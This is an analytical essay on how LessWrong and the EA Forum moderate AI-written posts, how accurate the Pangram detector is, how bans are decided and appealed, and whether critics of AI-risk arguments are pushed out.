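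The two reasons don't rule out the same text. Suppose a model writes an accurate paragraph explaining instrumental convergence, and the author checks every sentence and agrees with all of it. The author can answer questions about the paragraph, so readers have little to complain about under the argument from testimony. On Arnold's view, the paragraph may still waste their time, because nobody decided that those particular points were worth making. His argument therefore applies to more text, but it is harder to turn into a rule, since people also write dull paragraphs without AI.

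Arnold thought more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake if they made significant use of models in their writing. He would have made the blocks of AI text look like quotations, so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for the author's own writing.

### Dictation, rewriting and research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked whether the rule covered dictation. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Google's Gemini the recording and samples of his earlier writing, and edits what comes back. Habryka admitted he hadn't thought of transcription when working on the policy. He said that authors don't need a block for dictated text if the model edits it only lightly, and that a model can also suggest moving a section. He put the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

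Another user had dictated two-thirds of a long series of posts in this way and had worried about having to put the whole series in blocks. After rereading the cleaned-up transcripts, the user found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand. The user mostly blamed the dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough to explain complicated ideas.

A human draft that a model has rewritten usually belongs in a block, even if every idea in it is the author's. An author can instead ask the model for suggestions and type in the good ones. A moderator said that this approach avoided the main problem, and that the team had built its new editor partly so that models could leave comments on drafts. Authors who stand behind a heavily edited post can also ask the team for permission to leave out the blocks.

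The rules are much more lenient about using AI for research. Text that an author writes by hand needs no block, even if a model supplied the facts, examples and arguments. Authors can adopt a useful term from a model but can't copy whole phrases.

Some users thought this was the wrong way around. One cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about who had chosen the words, and suggested marking facts that nobody had checked independently. The discussion turned to a curated post on solar storms, whose author had used models in the research. One moderator first said that people had talked themselves into believing the post was full of major errors. After seeing a comment reporting an expert's opinion that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong", he conceded that the post probably contained more errors than he would have wanted. He still thought its main argument was sound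 and that complaints about the use of models missed the point.

Another commenter compared relying on a model's false claim to relying on a bad website, since in both cases the writer failed to check. The comparison is reasonable, but it means the policy does little to keep out a model's mistakes if writers put them in their own words.

### What a content block tells readers

Nanda objected more broadly that the policy put many kinds of AI assistance into one category, which he expected readers to take as a sign of worthless text. As he read the rules, he would have had to label four of his well-known posts. He said he would have either broken the rule or published them on his own blog. He proposed a tag with several levels of AI involvement, or a statement that the author stood by the text as if they had written every word.

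A moderator replied that a post labelled as half AI-written wouldn't preserve testimony, because readers couldn't tell which half to trust. He also didn't trust people to judge whether they really stood behind a text. New users regularly said they stood behind poor AI-written posts, and he had been surprised that experienced users misjudged this too.

The moderators then told Nanda that all four posts were fine. Each had scored 0.0, so none would have triggered the detector. One moderator suggested that whether other posts were acceptable might depend partly on their score on Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and partly on whether they seemed machine-written to a reader. Nanda was satisfied but pointed out that he couldn't have learned this from the policy.

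This bothered another user, who noticed that posts seemed to be judged by a detector or by Habryka's own judgment, although the written rule was about how the author had produced the text. An author who follows the written rule literally may put a good post in a block the moderators would never have asked for, while a less careful author will publish the same post without one.

Readers also disagreed about the look of the blocks, which differ from the surrounding text mainly in their font and a line naming the model. The announcement contained a block written by Claude, Anthropic's model. One reader missed it and nearly posted a complaint that the moderators were breaking their own policy. The designer had made the blocks subtle on purpose. He wanted curious readers to be able to find out where a passage came from, but feared that authors would avoid a more obtrusive format. Several users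 replied that they always wanted to know whether they were reading AI text.

### Automated research and a count of rejections

Shortly before the new policy took effect, one user argued that it would discourage people from using AI to do alignment research. Someone who spent months guiding a model to a good result would then have to persuade people to read something labelled as AI-written. The people who are best at producing such research may not be good at getting others to read it, especially if they aren't already well known on the site. The user suggested letting authors spend karma to have their work classed separately, or giving established users a kind of credit that they would lose by posting bad AI text.

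The moderator who replied stressed that researchers could use models as much as they liked, provided they labelled text the models had written. He didn't think models could yet do useful alignment research that took an expert only a little time to check and write up. He put the chance that AI companies would reach that point first at more than 80%, and thought LessWrong would then have to reconsider much more than its rules on text. The user thought this was too all-or-nothing, since academics were already using models to produce papers and might contribute something before then.

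The moderator also invited the user to look at LessWrong's list of rejected posts and say whether the site would be better with unmarked AI text. The user searched the list and found that moderators had manually rejected only about 12 posts for AI writing in six months. LessWrong had accepted 507 posts in February 2026 alone. The user concluded that manual rejections were less than 1% of posts, and would have accepted a rate of up to 10% to find out what AI-assisted authors could do.

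If the 12 were spread evenly, there were about two a month, equal to 0.4% of the number of posts accepted in February. This is a poor measure of how much AI text people were submitting, because software made the vast majority of the rejections for AI writing and the user didn't count those. The figures suggest that, at least for posts, the detector matters far more than the moderators' own impressions.

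### The EA Forum's automatic labels

Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, chose what they called the "liberal" option. They didn't want to ban AI text, because some writers found it helpful and some readers didn't mind it. They also didn't want to rely only on votes, because readers could waste time on a post that looked good before finding that it contained only a couple of ideas padded with repetition.

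The first version, published on May 7, 2026, required authors to disclose at the top of a post if a model had written some of it. Tremlett said that he partly wanted to slightly discourage using AI for a final draft. Some users disliked having to read these notices, and one thought that putting them at the top implied that the author had done something bad.

Disclosure notices didn't reliably show who had written a post, and were a better guide to how scrupulous its author was. Some authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added notices they didn't need. People who had put little effort into AI-generated posts began them by claiming that they had edited the text substantially and endorsed it.

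The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide whether a post needed a notice, and found it "remarkably accurate". On July 3 they dropped the requirement and began scanning every new post. Depending on the score, a post gets one of four results:

- no label
- "Partly AI-written"
- "Mostly AI-written"
- "~Entirely AI Written".

The moderators used broad bands so that the labels wouldn't depend on Pangram being exactly right, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. Authors can see the result before publishing by saving a post as a draft and waiting a few seconds. An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. The forum doesn't label comments or quick takes, but the moderators would still like people to disclose AI use in them.

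A label doesn't remove a post from the front page, but the moderators have been moving more low-quality posts to the personal blog category, and they wrote that a fully AI-written post was "overwhelmingly likely" to be one of these. They also said that anyone who used a model to mass-produce thoughtful-sounding replies would be banned under the existing spam rules.

In the comments, Brad West argued that the policy made the wrong distinction, because one person can restate a model's bad reasoning in their own words, while another can work through many drafts with a model to state their own ideas clearly. Nick Laing, a frequent contributor, accepted this but said he cared as much about contact with another person as about the quality of the ideas. He thought readers had a right to know whose words they were reading, which they can't learn from votes, however good the voters' judgment is.

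### How accurate is Pangram?

Researchers who have tested Pangram agree that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI text. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a finance paper, cites a 2025 comparison by Jabarian and Imas in which Pangram was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors in a small test that included text from recent models.

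Two larger tests came out in October 2026. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 language model versions rewrite some of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran the detector on a large sample of older web pages. An August paper, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), also looked at abstracts that a model had edited only lightly.

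| Test | Human-written texts wrongly flagged | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 of 200 | Caught all of it |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 abstracts | Missed most rewrites by one new model |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 2 of 20,100 web pages | Caught 71% of AI text in languages other than English |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | None of the abstracts from 2013–15 | Flagged 64% to 80% of lightly edited abstracts |

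One error in 5,000 is a rate of 0.02%. LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February. If humans had written all of them, a detector with this error rate would wrongly flag about one post every ten months at that volume. With so few errors in the test, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%, or about one post every two months. Both estimates assume that forum posts are as easy to classify as scientific abstracts, and that LessWrong's threshold is no stricter than Pangram's own. The site's moderators have lowered their threshold at least once.

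Pangram is much less reliable at catching AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's older models and tested them on its newer ones. Most worked well, but the detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8% on rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model whose vocabulary differed sharply from that of Meta's earlier models. Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after a "humanizer" had disguised them. The absence of a label on an EA Forum post therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

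Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting detectors whenever a new model comes out, which would also help when Pangram itself changes. They tested version 3.3.2, the web study used Pangram 4, and the EA Forum's policy doesn't specify a version. Neither forum seems to have revised its rules since July 2026, but the same rules can produce different labels after the detector is updated.

### Mistaken rejections and non-native writers

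LessWrong does seem to reject some human writing as AI-written. Laing's first LessWrong comment, a short discussion of a melatonin study, was rejected on those grounds, though he says he has never used a model to write or edit a forum comment. He went through it paragraph by paragraph and admitted, "a bit horrified", that the opening sentence was bland enough to have come from a machine. He didn't know whether software or a moderator had rejected it. Laing isn't against such rules, and told the EA Forum's moderators in May 2026 that he would prefer a policy closer to LessWrong's.

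Tests on thousands of abstracts and web pages don't show how often this happens with short comments. A moderator's own impression may also be less reliable than a detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), admissions officers identified AI-written essays better than chance but far worse than commercial detectors.

People writing in a second language face a further difficulty. *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* describes how LessWrong removed its author's comment as AI-generated. The author had written the comment, about why people idealize foreign cultures, and then asked a model to check the grammar and phrasing. They said that when a model changed a sentence, they assumed the model was right and their own English was wrong. They couldn't easily tell good human prose from the style that moderators objected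 to. They had started taking out anything that sounded too smooth, and sometimes put their non-native quirks back in.

One reply called the rules unfair because readers tend to take broken English as a sign of poor thinking. But a professional editor said that AI-sounding prose put readers off much more than slightly broken English did, and advised asking a model to correct only typos.

Evidence from outside the forums suggests that AI detectors are no more likely to wrongly flag non-native writers than native ones. Isley and colleagues examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program, mainly with the detector GPTZero, and found no sign of this bias against international applicants or people who had taken an English test. But 69% of international applicants in the latest year had submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written, compared with 39% of domestic applicants.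 Non-native writers have more reason to ask a model for help, so rules against its style will affect them more even if the detector makes no mistakes.

LessWrong's 2026 policy should help because it explicitly allows light editing. The removed comment was written under the 2025 rules, which prohibited "unedited or lightly-edited LLM content" but didn't specify how to treat human-written text that a model had checked. The EA Forum goes further and recommends using a model to correct grammar.

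The detector is the weak point. If Pangram flags most lightly edited abstracts, it may also flag forum posts that the written rules allow, though the edits in that study may have gone further than fixing typos. Such flags wouldn't exactly be wrong, since a model did change the text, but an author on LessWrong could follow the policy and still have a post rejected automatically. On the EA Forum, the same author would at worst get a label, and could see it before anyone else did.

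## How bans are decided, announced and appealed

LessWrong users can complain to the moderators if the site's software wrongly rejects their post or if the moderators ban them. Everyone else has to judge the moderators' decisions from what the moderators publish.

### What LessWrong's log shows

Achmiz asked for a public moderation log under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* and suggested copying the one on Lobsters, a technology news site. LessWrong announced its own log in June 2018.

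The log on LessWrong's moderation page shows the post each deleted comment was on, who deleted the comment, and the reason, if there is one. A reason was listed for only three of ten deletions from around the summer of 2024. For two, the reason was that the comment's author had deleted it, and for the third it was "whoops, duplicate". Ordinary users made most of the ten deletions, so the log covers authors who moderate their own posts as well as staff. The log doesn't include the text of deleted comments, so readers can't judge whether a deletion was fair.

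Other tables on the page list author bans and restrictions on individual users, again without a column for reasons. The list of rejected posts and comments is more useful because visitors can read what was rejected. In 2024, for example, it included a "Quantum Web Hypothesis" developed with an AI over two years and a comment that said only "Much Needed Article."

Until 2021, LessWrong's moderators updated a list of bans and warnings, with links to the relevant threads. They wrote there that the vast majority of bans were for new users who broke the rules in their first comments. They have explained some later bans in public comments. Even so, in April 2024 a user published a post called "What's with all the bans recently?", which drew 83 comments.

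### What the EA Forum announces

The EA Forum's list of moderator comments is less complete but explains much more. In one notice, the moderators banned a user for six months because they believed he controlled four accounts that had voted on or reacted to his post. In another, they banned a user for three months for rudeness, noting that they had already warned this person about it.

Private warnings don't appear there, so the list can't show how often moderators warn people, or whether they treat well-known users more gently.

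The table shows what an outsider can usually find out.

| Action | Public? | Reasons? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong comment deletion | Logged, without the text | Often none | Complaint to the team |
| LessWrong rejection | Yes, without the author's name | Standard explanation | Message to the team, or a new submission |
| LessWrong site ban | Sometimes announced | Detailed in a few cases | Complaint to the team; Habryka has the final say |
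| EA Forum warning | Sometimes | Yes, if public | Online form |
| EA Forum removal | Not always | The moderators tell the author and will discuss it | Online form |
| EA Forum ban | Often announced | Usually | Online form |

### One administrator

Habryka considered appointing judges before he banned Achmiz for what he saw as a corrosive style of criticism. The head moderator would have chosen the judges, but they would have had fixed terms and substantial independence. Habryka decided against this partly because judging such cases takes a lot of work, and good judges would be hard to find and expensive. He also expected them to do the job half-heartedly, since their salaries and reputations wouldn't depend on how well LessWrong did. He thought organizations often use committees to make a decision harder to attack, and he wanted users to be able to talk to the person responsible, who could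 change his mind during the conversation.

These are good reasons for having someone in charge of the site, but they are weaker when that person is involved in the dispute. Habryka had spent about a hundred hours on Achmiz in almost every year since the relaunch. He knew the case better than any other judge would have, but he was judging someone he had been arguing with for years.

Vaniver, the Lightcone board member, had suggested something like ostracism in ancient Athens, where citizens could vote to exile a person for ten years. A vote would have shown whether most users wanted Achmiz gone, which complaints to moderators couldn't show. But Vaniver saw drawbacks. Voters would know less than the moderators, a thousand of them might together spend more time on the question than the moderators had, and a vote wouldn't give the user an earlier chance to improve.

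Habryka promised four safeguards instead:

- He would take at least a few days away from any active argument before banning someone with a substantial comment history.
- He would encourage colleagues who disagreed with him to publish their views.
- He would make past decisions easier to find, so that users could work out what to expect.
- He would almost always let the affected person publish a defense on LessWrong.

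Habryka kept the last promise in Achmiz's case. Besides the two weeks of comments, he offered to add a statement of about 3,000 words to the announcement. The ban also came weeks after the summer's argument. Arnold's partly dissenting comment on the rules for AI text shows that staff can disagree with Habryka publicly, though it was about a policy and not a ban.

It is less clear that past decisions have become easier to find. Habryka said he had started redesigning the moderation page to show a history of moderators' comments and the principles behind them. The page now lists at least one automatic rate limit, but this is much less than a searchable record of cases.

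Someone who still objects can message the team or write a post, and Habryka said he would read it. They can also try to persuade Yudkowsky to give Habryka's job to someone else, or Lightcone's board to remove him as chief executive. Habryka said he wasn't sure exactly how this would work, and there is no other appeal above him. He asked people who gave up on LessWrong to say so publicly, so that he would know and others could see how much support the site had.

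Some users judged how Habryka made the decision separately from the decision itself. One user had always found Achmiz's comments valuable and was unconvinced by the examples against him, but still approved of Habryka making such decisions alone and explaining them openly.

### A team that consults

*Some moderation team principles* (Addison and Lizka, 2025) contains part of the EA Forum moderators' internal handbook. A moderator can usually issue a warning alone but should consult the rest of the team before a ban or other restriction. If the moderators can't agree, they may have to vote. When considering an unusual decision, they should also ask whether they would be willing to treat it as a general policy.

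The handbook's approach to dissent differs from Habryka's. According to *Some moderation team principles*, moderators should settle most disagreements privately but shouldn't pretend to agree. They can tell users that someone objected to a decision, but not who. Withholding the name protects a moderator from pressure by a banned user's friends, but it also makes it harder for users to learn whose judgment they can trust.

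A team can keep people with a conflict of interest out of a decision. In two cases of voting with several accounts, some moderators had ties to the user, so the team revealed the user's identity to only some of its members, and those who chose the penalty saw anonymized information. An engineer has to retrieve the voting data for such investigations, which one moderator estimated happened no more than once or twice a month. Habryka couldn't have judged Achmiz without knowing who he was, since the complaint was about years of public comments, but a panel could at least have left out people who had argued with Achmiz.

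### The ban of Charles He

The EA Forum's moderators suspended Charles He for six months in 2022, after three earlier bans. Their notice, which several of them wrote together after a lot of discussion, linked to those bans and to the comments they objected to, including a serious insult to another user. He had edited the insult and withdrawn some of his remarks, but the moderators didn't think this was enough, and they expected more of him because of his record.

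That December, the moderators extended the ban to ten years because they believed he had been posting from new accounts. They had suspended several accounts and invited the owners to write in if this was a mistake. They were not more than 99% sure about any single account, but were about 99% sure that at least one was his.

Those two levels of confidence can be very different. If four accounts each had an independent 70% chance of being his, the chance that none was his would be 0.3^4, or about 0.8%, so the moderators could be 99% sure that he had evaded the ban. Yet on average 1.2 of the four accounts would belong to someone else. Being 99% sure that he evaded the ban justifies punishing him but not banning every suspected account, so the moderators' invitation to object was important.

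The banned user confirmed that he had created several accounts, opening a new one each time the moderators banned the last. He said he had revealed his identity several times and saw what he was doing as a protest. He argued that his comments had been useful, citing one that questioned Bankman-Fried's business. He also wanted the forum to give people time to reply after a very long ban, as some other forums do.

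One user thought the decision reflected worse on the moderators than on He, whose behavior had been improving. This user also accused the moderators of being lenient with insiders, but didn't identify a case that others could check. Another replied that moderation would mean nothing if people could ignore bans, but found the ten-year term "kind of silly" and would have preferred an indefinite ban with a later review. A third also wanted He to be able to ask to return after a stated period.

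I think an indefinite ban with a review date would have been better. The moderators had to respond to the evasion, or banned users could have ignored any future ban. But a jump from six months to ten years gave He little reason to cooperate, and nobody could know what he would be like in 2032. The moderators later found what they believed was another of his accounts and made the ban indefinite, though they said he could appeal.

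### Who hears an appeal

Anyone can appeal an EA Forum moderation decision through an online form, anonymously if they wish, for themselves or someone else. Lizka's guide to norms says the moderators are working on a process for someone outside the team to review every submission. Jason, the user who wanted a human check on automatic limits, quoted this statement in a discussion of an earlier ban and asked who would decide appeals. The August 2025 version of the guide still described the process as unfinished.

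The moderators have reversed a ban after other users appealed. They had banned one user for a month over a post that asked whether murdering meat-eaters could be "ethical". Two established users, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo, argued that this was a philosophical question and not a call to violence. Two moderators and an advisor who hadn't taken part in the original decision reviewed it. Two of the three thought the post broke the rule against advocating major harm, but only one of those two favored a ban for it.

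The reviewers also considered the user's record. The user had −38 karma, and the reviewers believed the user had submitted similar material from a second account and then appeared to lie about it. They replaced the ban with a warning and, for the remaining three weeks, a limit of one comment every three days and one post a week. The moderator who wrote the original notice apologized for rushing it and using template language.

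New reviewers considered this appeal and reached a different result. But they said they couldn't put as much effort into most cases involving users who were new or in poor standing. They made the effort here partly because established users had raised points that deserved attention. A newcomer who uses the same form without such supporters may get a much quicker review. The reviewers also voted not to republish the offending post, so other users had to rely on the reviewers' description of it.

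### Reasons and reputations

The moderators' handbook warns against shaming users "in front of others for arbitrary reasons", because people who fear this will hesitate to criticize anything. It also says that moderators should be able to explain their decisions, but the two aims conflict whenever a notice names someone.

Users argued about ban lengths most in cases of vote manipulation. The moderators banned one account for a month for 12 double votes on a single day. They had earlier banned another user for two months for 13, although most of those were probably accidental. A third user, with more than 200 double votes, got six months. Because the notices were public, a user could compare the penalties and Jason could ask why they differed.

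In one case, the moderators removed a user's name from a notice after publishing it and said they were rethinking their policy. In the case of the 12 votes, they named a little-used pseudonymous account rather than the user's main one. One participant thought that attaching a real name to such a minor offense was a much harsher penalty than the ban, and that the moderators should first tell people privately to stop. Others replied that leaving a first offense unpunished would encourage cheating, and that after FTX the community should be wary of hiding misconduct.

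Jason doubted that moderators needed to name the person who broke a rule in order to explain it. He suggested letting suspended users choose whether moderators disclosed their names, and announcing the decision only after any appeal. This would preserve most of the benefit of an announcement, because users need to know the offense, the evidence and the penalty to judge whether moderators are consistent, but usually don't need the name. Well-known users are an exception, because people will notice their absence and may invent worse reasons for it.

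Public notices are also less fair when readers can't see the evidence. Anyone can read a rude comment and decide whether it deserved a ban, but only the moderators can see voting data. Jason therefore wanted users accused of deception to be able to reply publicly, and in the six-month case the moderators said they would offer to feature a response. In another case, the evidence was an email in which a new user called the moderators "dipshits" because nobody had approved his post over a weekend. They banned him indefinitely and offered to publish the email, with his permission, if he disputed their description.

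### Do explanations change behavior?

Explanations may also help people follow the rules later, but the evidence from the forums' own cases is mixed. The user who had submitted similar posts from two accounts stopped using the second one after staff asked. The user who was banned for three months for rudeness had ignored a warning, and a user named He evaded a ban that the moderators had explained in detail.

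Neither forum seems to have measured this systematically. LessWrong could do so by giving a random half of the newcomers it rejects a specific reason and the other half a standard message. It would have to count the people who leave as well as those who break the rules again. Suppose each group has 100 people. With specific reasons, 60 try again and the moderators reject 12 of them. With the standard message, 30 try again and the moderators reject 9. The standard message leads to fewer repeat rejections, but only because fewer people return. Among those who do, 20% of the group given specific reasons are rejected again, compared with 30% of the other group, and the site gains 48 acceptable contributors instead of 21.

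## Whether the rules keep outside critics from being heard

Bans probably explain few of the cases in which a critic falls silent, though they attract the most attention on these forums. Someone who thinks LessWrong exaggerates the danger of AI can drop out at four stages. They may never post. Moderators may reject their first post. If it gets through, readers may downvote them until software or a moderator limits how often they can post. Or they may get fed up and leave.

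The public can see much more at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What the public can check |
|---|---|
| Never posting | Nothing, unless the person explains it later |
| Rejection | The text of rejected LessWrong posts and comments, without authors' names |
| Downvotes and rate limits | Scores, and LessWrong's list of users whom moderators have restricted |
| Leaving | A few farewell posts |

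The evidence is best for the third stage, but the forums probably miss the most critics at the first. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA*, by the pseudonymous skeptic titotal, uses a generous figure of 20,000 for the effective altruist and rationalist community, or about one in every 60,000 people in the developed world. Nearly everyone who could write a good criticism of the arguments about AI risk is therefore outside the community. Most of them have probably never considered posting on either forum, and moderators aren't to blame for that.

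Some people who know the forums keep quiet because they fear for their careers, as users of burner accounts explained. Others adapt to the forums' norms. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes from the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a man called Adrian who develops ideas by free association and likes to explain them through parables and anecdotes. He feels pressure to hide this because it doesn't fit LessWrong's norms. One vignette can't show how common his experience is, and readers of his posts couldn't tell that he felt this pressure.

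### Arnold's grid

Arnold answered the charge of bias in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. He accepted that voters sometimes downvote people for disagreeing with the majority, and said he would be quite worried if it happened a lot. He thought the reception of a post or comment usually depended on its quality as well as its position:

| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the LessWrong consensus** | Somewhat upvoted, or heavily if it is funny or moving | Well upvoted |
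| **Disagrees with it** | Somewhat downvoted, or heavily if it is rude | Heavily upvoted |

If Arnold is right, a good critic does at least as well as a good supporter. He added that some medium-quality dissent also gets a few upvotes. He thought the people who complained about downvotes had mostly argued badly or repeated old points without answering the standard replies. He based this on looking at voting patterns but gave no counts.

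The grid also includes the admission that weak comments usually gain karma if they agree with the majority and lose it if they don't. Arnold said it was fair to ask whether this was reasonable, but he basically trusted voters to identify what the site needed less of.

The difference matters because the automatic rate limits depend on the combined score of a user's good and bad comments. Suppose two newcomers each write 20 comments, 4 of them good and 16 weak. The first agrees with the majority and earns 5 points for each good comment and 1 for each weak one, for a total of 36. The second disagrees, and earns 8 points for each good comment because readers are especially impressed by them, but loses 2 for each weak one, for a total of 0. The software limits the second newcomer to three comments a day and leaves the first alone, although both write equally well. These numbers are invented, but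 the pattern matches Arnold's grid. Newcomers who disagree with LessWrong therefore have less room to learn by making mistakes and have to be good almost from the start.

Posts also lack the separate agreement vote that comments have, a problem that a self-described contrarian pointed out in *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025). The writer had spent hours on posts that received a couple of downvotes and no explanation, and wanted everyone who downvoted a post to give a reason, even if it was only 30 characters long.

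The author predicted that readers would downvote this post too, and its score fell to −17 from 12 votes. But readers also explained what was wrong with it. One had to read it twice, partly because it discussed its recommendation before stating it. The same reader said that readers don't care how long a post took to write, just as customers at a food market don't care how long the cooking took. The author made several changes, and a later listing gives the post a score of −3. This fits Arnold's account better than the author's. A badly written post would have lost karma whatever opinion it expressed, so the downvotes weren't good evidence that readers were suppressing an unpopular opinion.

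### Who wrote the admired dissent

Arnold cited Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute and Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" as examples of popular dissent, and saw the second as a kind of successor to the first. Karnofsky had criticized Yudkowsky's own institute on the site Yudkowsky founded, so LessWrong clearly doesn't punish all criticism of its founder.

Like Karnofsky, however, Christiano was already well known to the people he was criticizing. He was an alignment researcher who agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem deserved attention but disagreed about how hard it was.

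Disagreement of this sort is common inside the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts how advanced AI might go wrong and what people should do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more of the experts opposed the standard positions than the interviewer had expected.

The cases of Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who have argued on LessWrong that an AI takeover is unlikely, are harder to judge. In 2024, a LessWrong user who considered Belrose one of the site's best contributors on how AI systems work in practice complained about the "wall of downvotes" on her profile. Downvotes alone can't show whether readers objected to her conclusions or to particular arguments. Belrose and Pope also know the forum's standard arguments and can answer them in its own vocabulary. So can titotal, whose estimate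 of the community's size relies on the community's own surveys.

A true outsider doesn't have these advantages. In an EA Forum discussion, one user praised effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers as very open to ideas from anyone, reasoning that someone influential would probably read a good idea posted on a public forum. Another partly agreed, but said the idea generally had to accept several of the community's premises. A critic who thinks AI companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms rejects one of those premises.

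### The restrictions of 2024

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from the April 2024 thread about bans. Its author, whom the moderators had just restricted for the third time, went through the list of restricted users to find out why they had been restricted. The author expected the reason to be their views on AI, because LessWrong's owners take the danger of AI very seriously.

The list didn't support this. The author described about 15 users, leaving out several whose negative karma made it obvious why they were on the list. At least four of the 15 shared the owners' pessimism about AI. One had defended religion, another had tried to apply the humanities to AI alignment, and a third had published posts that a commenter said sounded like advertisements. Another had received heavy downvotes for a comment about AI that the author found reasonable. The author gave up the original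 explanation but still thought some of the most intelligent people on the list held mainstream views on AI.

This survey weakens the claim that moderators set out to remove skeptics, but it can't rule out a smaller bias. The author had a grievance and classified people after skimming their comments. Four of the 15 people were pessimists, which might be low if most active users are pessimists. The author didn't record a view on AI for several of the others, so the survey can't show whether skeptics were overrepresented.

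Most of the people on the list were probably added because of an experiment. A moderator said the team was testing a rule that flagged users after about five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma, counting only comments that already had a negative score. The moderator and Habryka reviewed the flagged users, and Habryka decided whom to limit. They imposed a limit in 60% of cases. The moderator didn't think the rule had "an amazing track record so far".

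The rule gave established users a large say in whose record the moderators examined. These users have read the site the longest and are probably more likely than newcomers to share its views. Moderators could spare someone whom established users had downvoted unfairly, and they apparently stopped many limits, but their review couldn't catch a weak commenter whom those users had upvoted for agreeing with them.

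Habryka wrote that he always asked himself whether he was tempted to restrict someone for disagreeing with him, and that he felt he applied a higher standard before restricting an opponent. He wanted users to complain if moderators ever punished an opinion that someone had reached by sensible reasoning. But he was comfortable judging the reasoning itself. He thought LessWrong was probably the wrong place for people who argue from authority, dislike talking in probabilities, can't keep several conflicting models in mind, or don't want to break things down into mechanisms.

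This distinction between conclusions and methods works well when both sides reason in LessWrong's style. It disadvantages a sociologist who explains AI companies in terms of power and institutions, or a professor who says that most specialists reject a technical claim. The professor is arguing from authority, but readers who can't judge the claim themselves may have good reason to listen. A moderator who treats opinions fairly can therefore still restrict more people from some disciplines than from others.

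Habryka also wrote that the team owed explanations to longtime users but mostly not to new ones. After spending hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback, he had found that it seldom helped, especially after the first attempt, except with teenagers and people still learning English. Users whom moderators had limited manually saw no reason for the limit when they tried to comment. One of them asked why a comment could fall to −15 without anybody pointing out a mistake. Bhauth knew the site well enough to complain about an automatic limit and, when the limit then disappeared, joked that it must be a "self-correcting system". An outsider is less likely to know where to complain or to receive a long answer.

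Restricted users' claims about their own cases also need checking. The thread's author claimed never to have received a warning. Habryka then quoted earlier private messages telling the author that most people didn't seem to find the comments helpful enough and that "the rate limit is your warning". This convinced a participant who had wanted to see such evidence.

One commenter did report leaving because of a limit, received after joining a similar thread a year earlier. The commenter believed the reason for the limit was not fully agreeing with the majority, and wrote that better conversations were already happening elsewhere. The same comment insulted Yudkowsky, so readers may have disliked the tone of this person's writing as well as its content. Another participant, with a milder complaint, thought LessWrong had too few people who were wrong in intelligent ways, and that without them,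 important ideas that everyone took for granted would never get a proper debate.

### Critics who publish in journals

Academic critics often bypass the forums. In 2024 the journal *First Monday* published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and her colleagues. They studied how people concerned about advanced AI had formed a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, and analyzed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, a close description of a group's culture. A talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a companion project on how alignment researchers work.

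Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, in which recruitment and research strengthen each other. They describe a hypothetical computer science student who discovers the forums, chooses a career in AI because of them, and then reads research on the same forums in the evenings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarizes the study as finding that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence but also make it more likely that everyone will think alike. Members rely heavily on trust and reputation. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed added that people post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's work because they find it so urgent.

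If this is right, moderation explains only part of the community's insularity. A critic whose posts all passed moderation could still have little influence on people whose jobs, reading and friends come from the same network. But the study is about how the community maintains itself, not whether a critical post does worse than an equally good supportive one.

The paper's reception on LessWrong is a small example. Someone posted its abstract and introduction there. Nobody suppressed the criticism, but none of the three comments discussed it. The first commenter found the text hard to read and couldn't find its main point. The poster replied that they weren't one of the paper's authors. The third comment was about formatting abstracts to make them easier to read.

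Critics can run into similar resistance in academia, where LessWrong's rules don't apply. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell and Metcalf had edited the issue of *First Monday* containing Ahmed's paper. Burrell had collected articles about power in the AI industry that had struggled to find a publisher, including one of her own that a conference had rejected. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had found some of the articles too negative about the research community or too ready to generalize about people. He believed even interdisciplinary computing venues pressured authors not to criticize the community too strongly.

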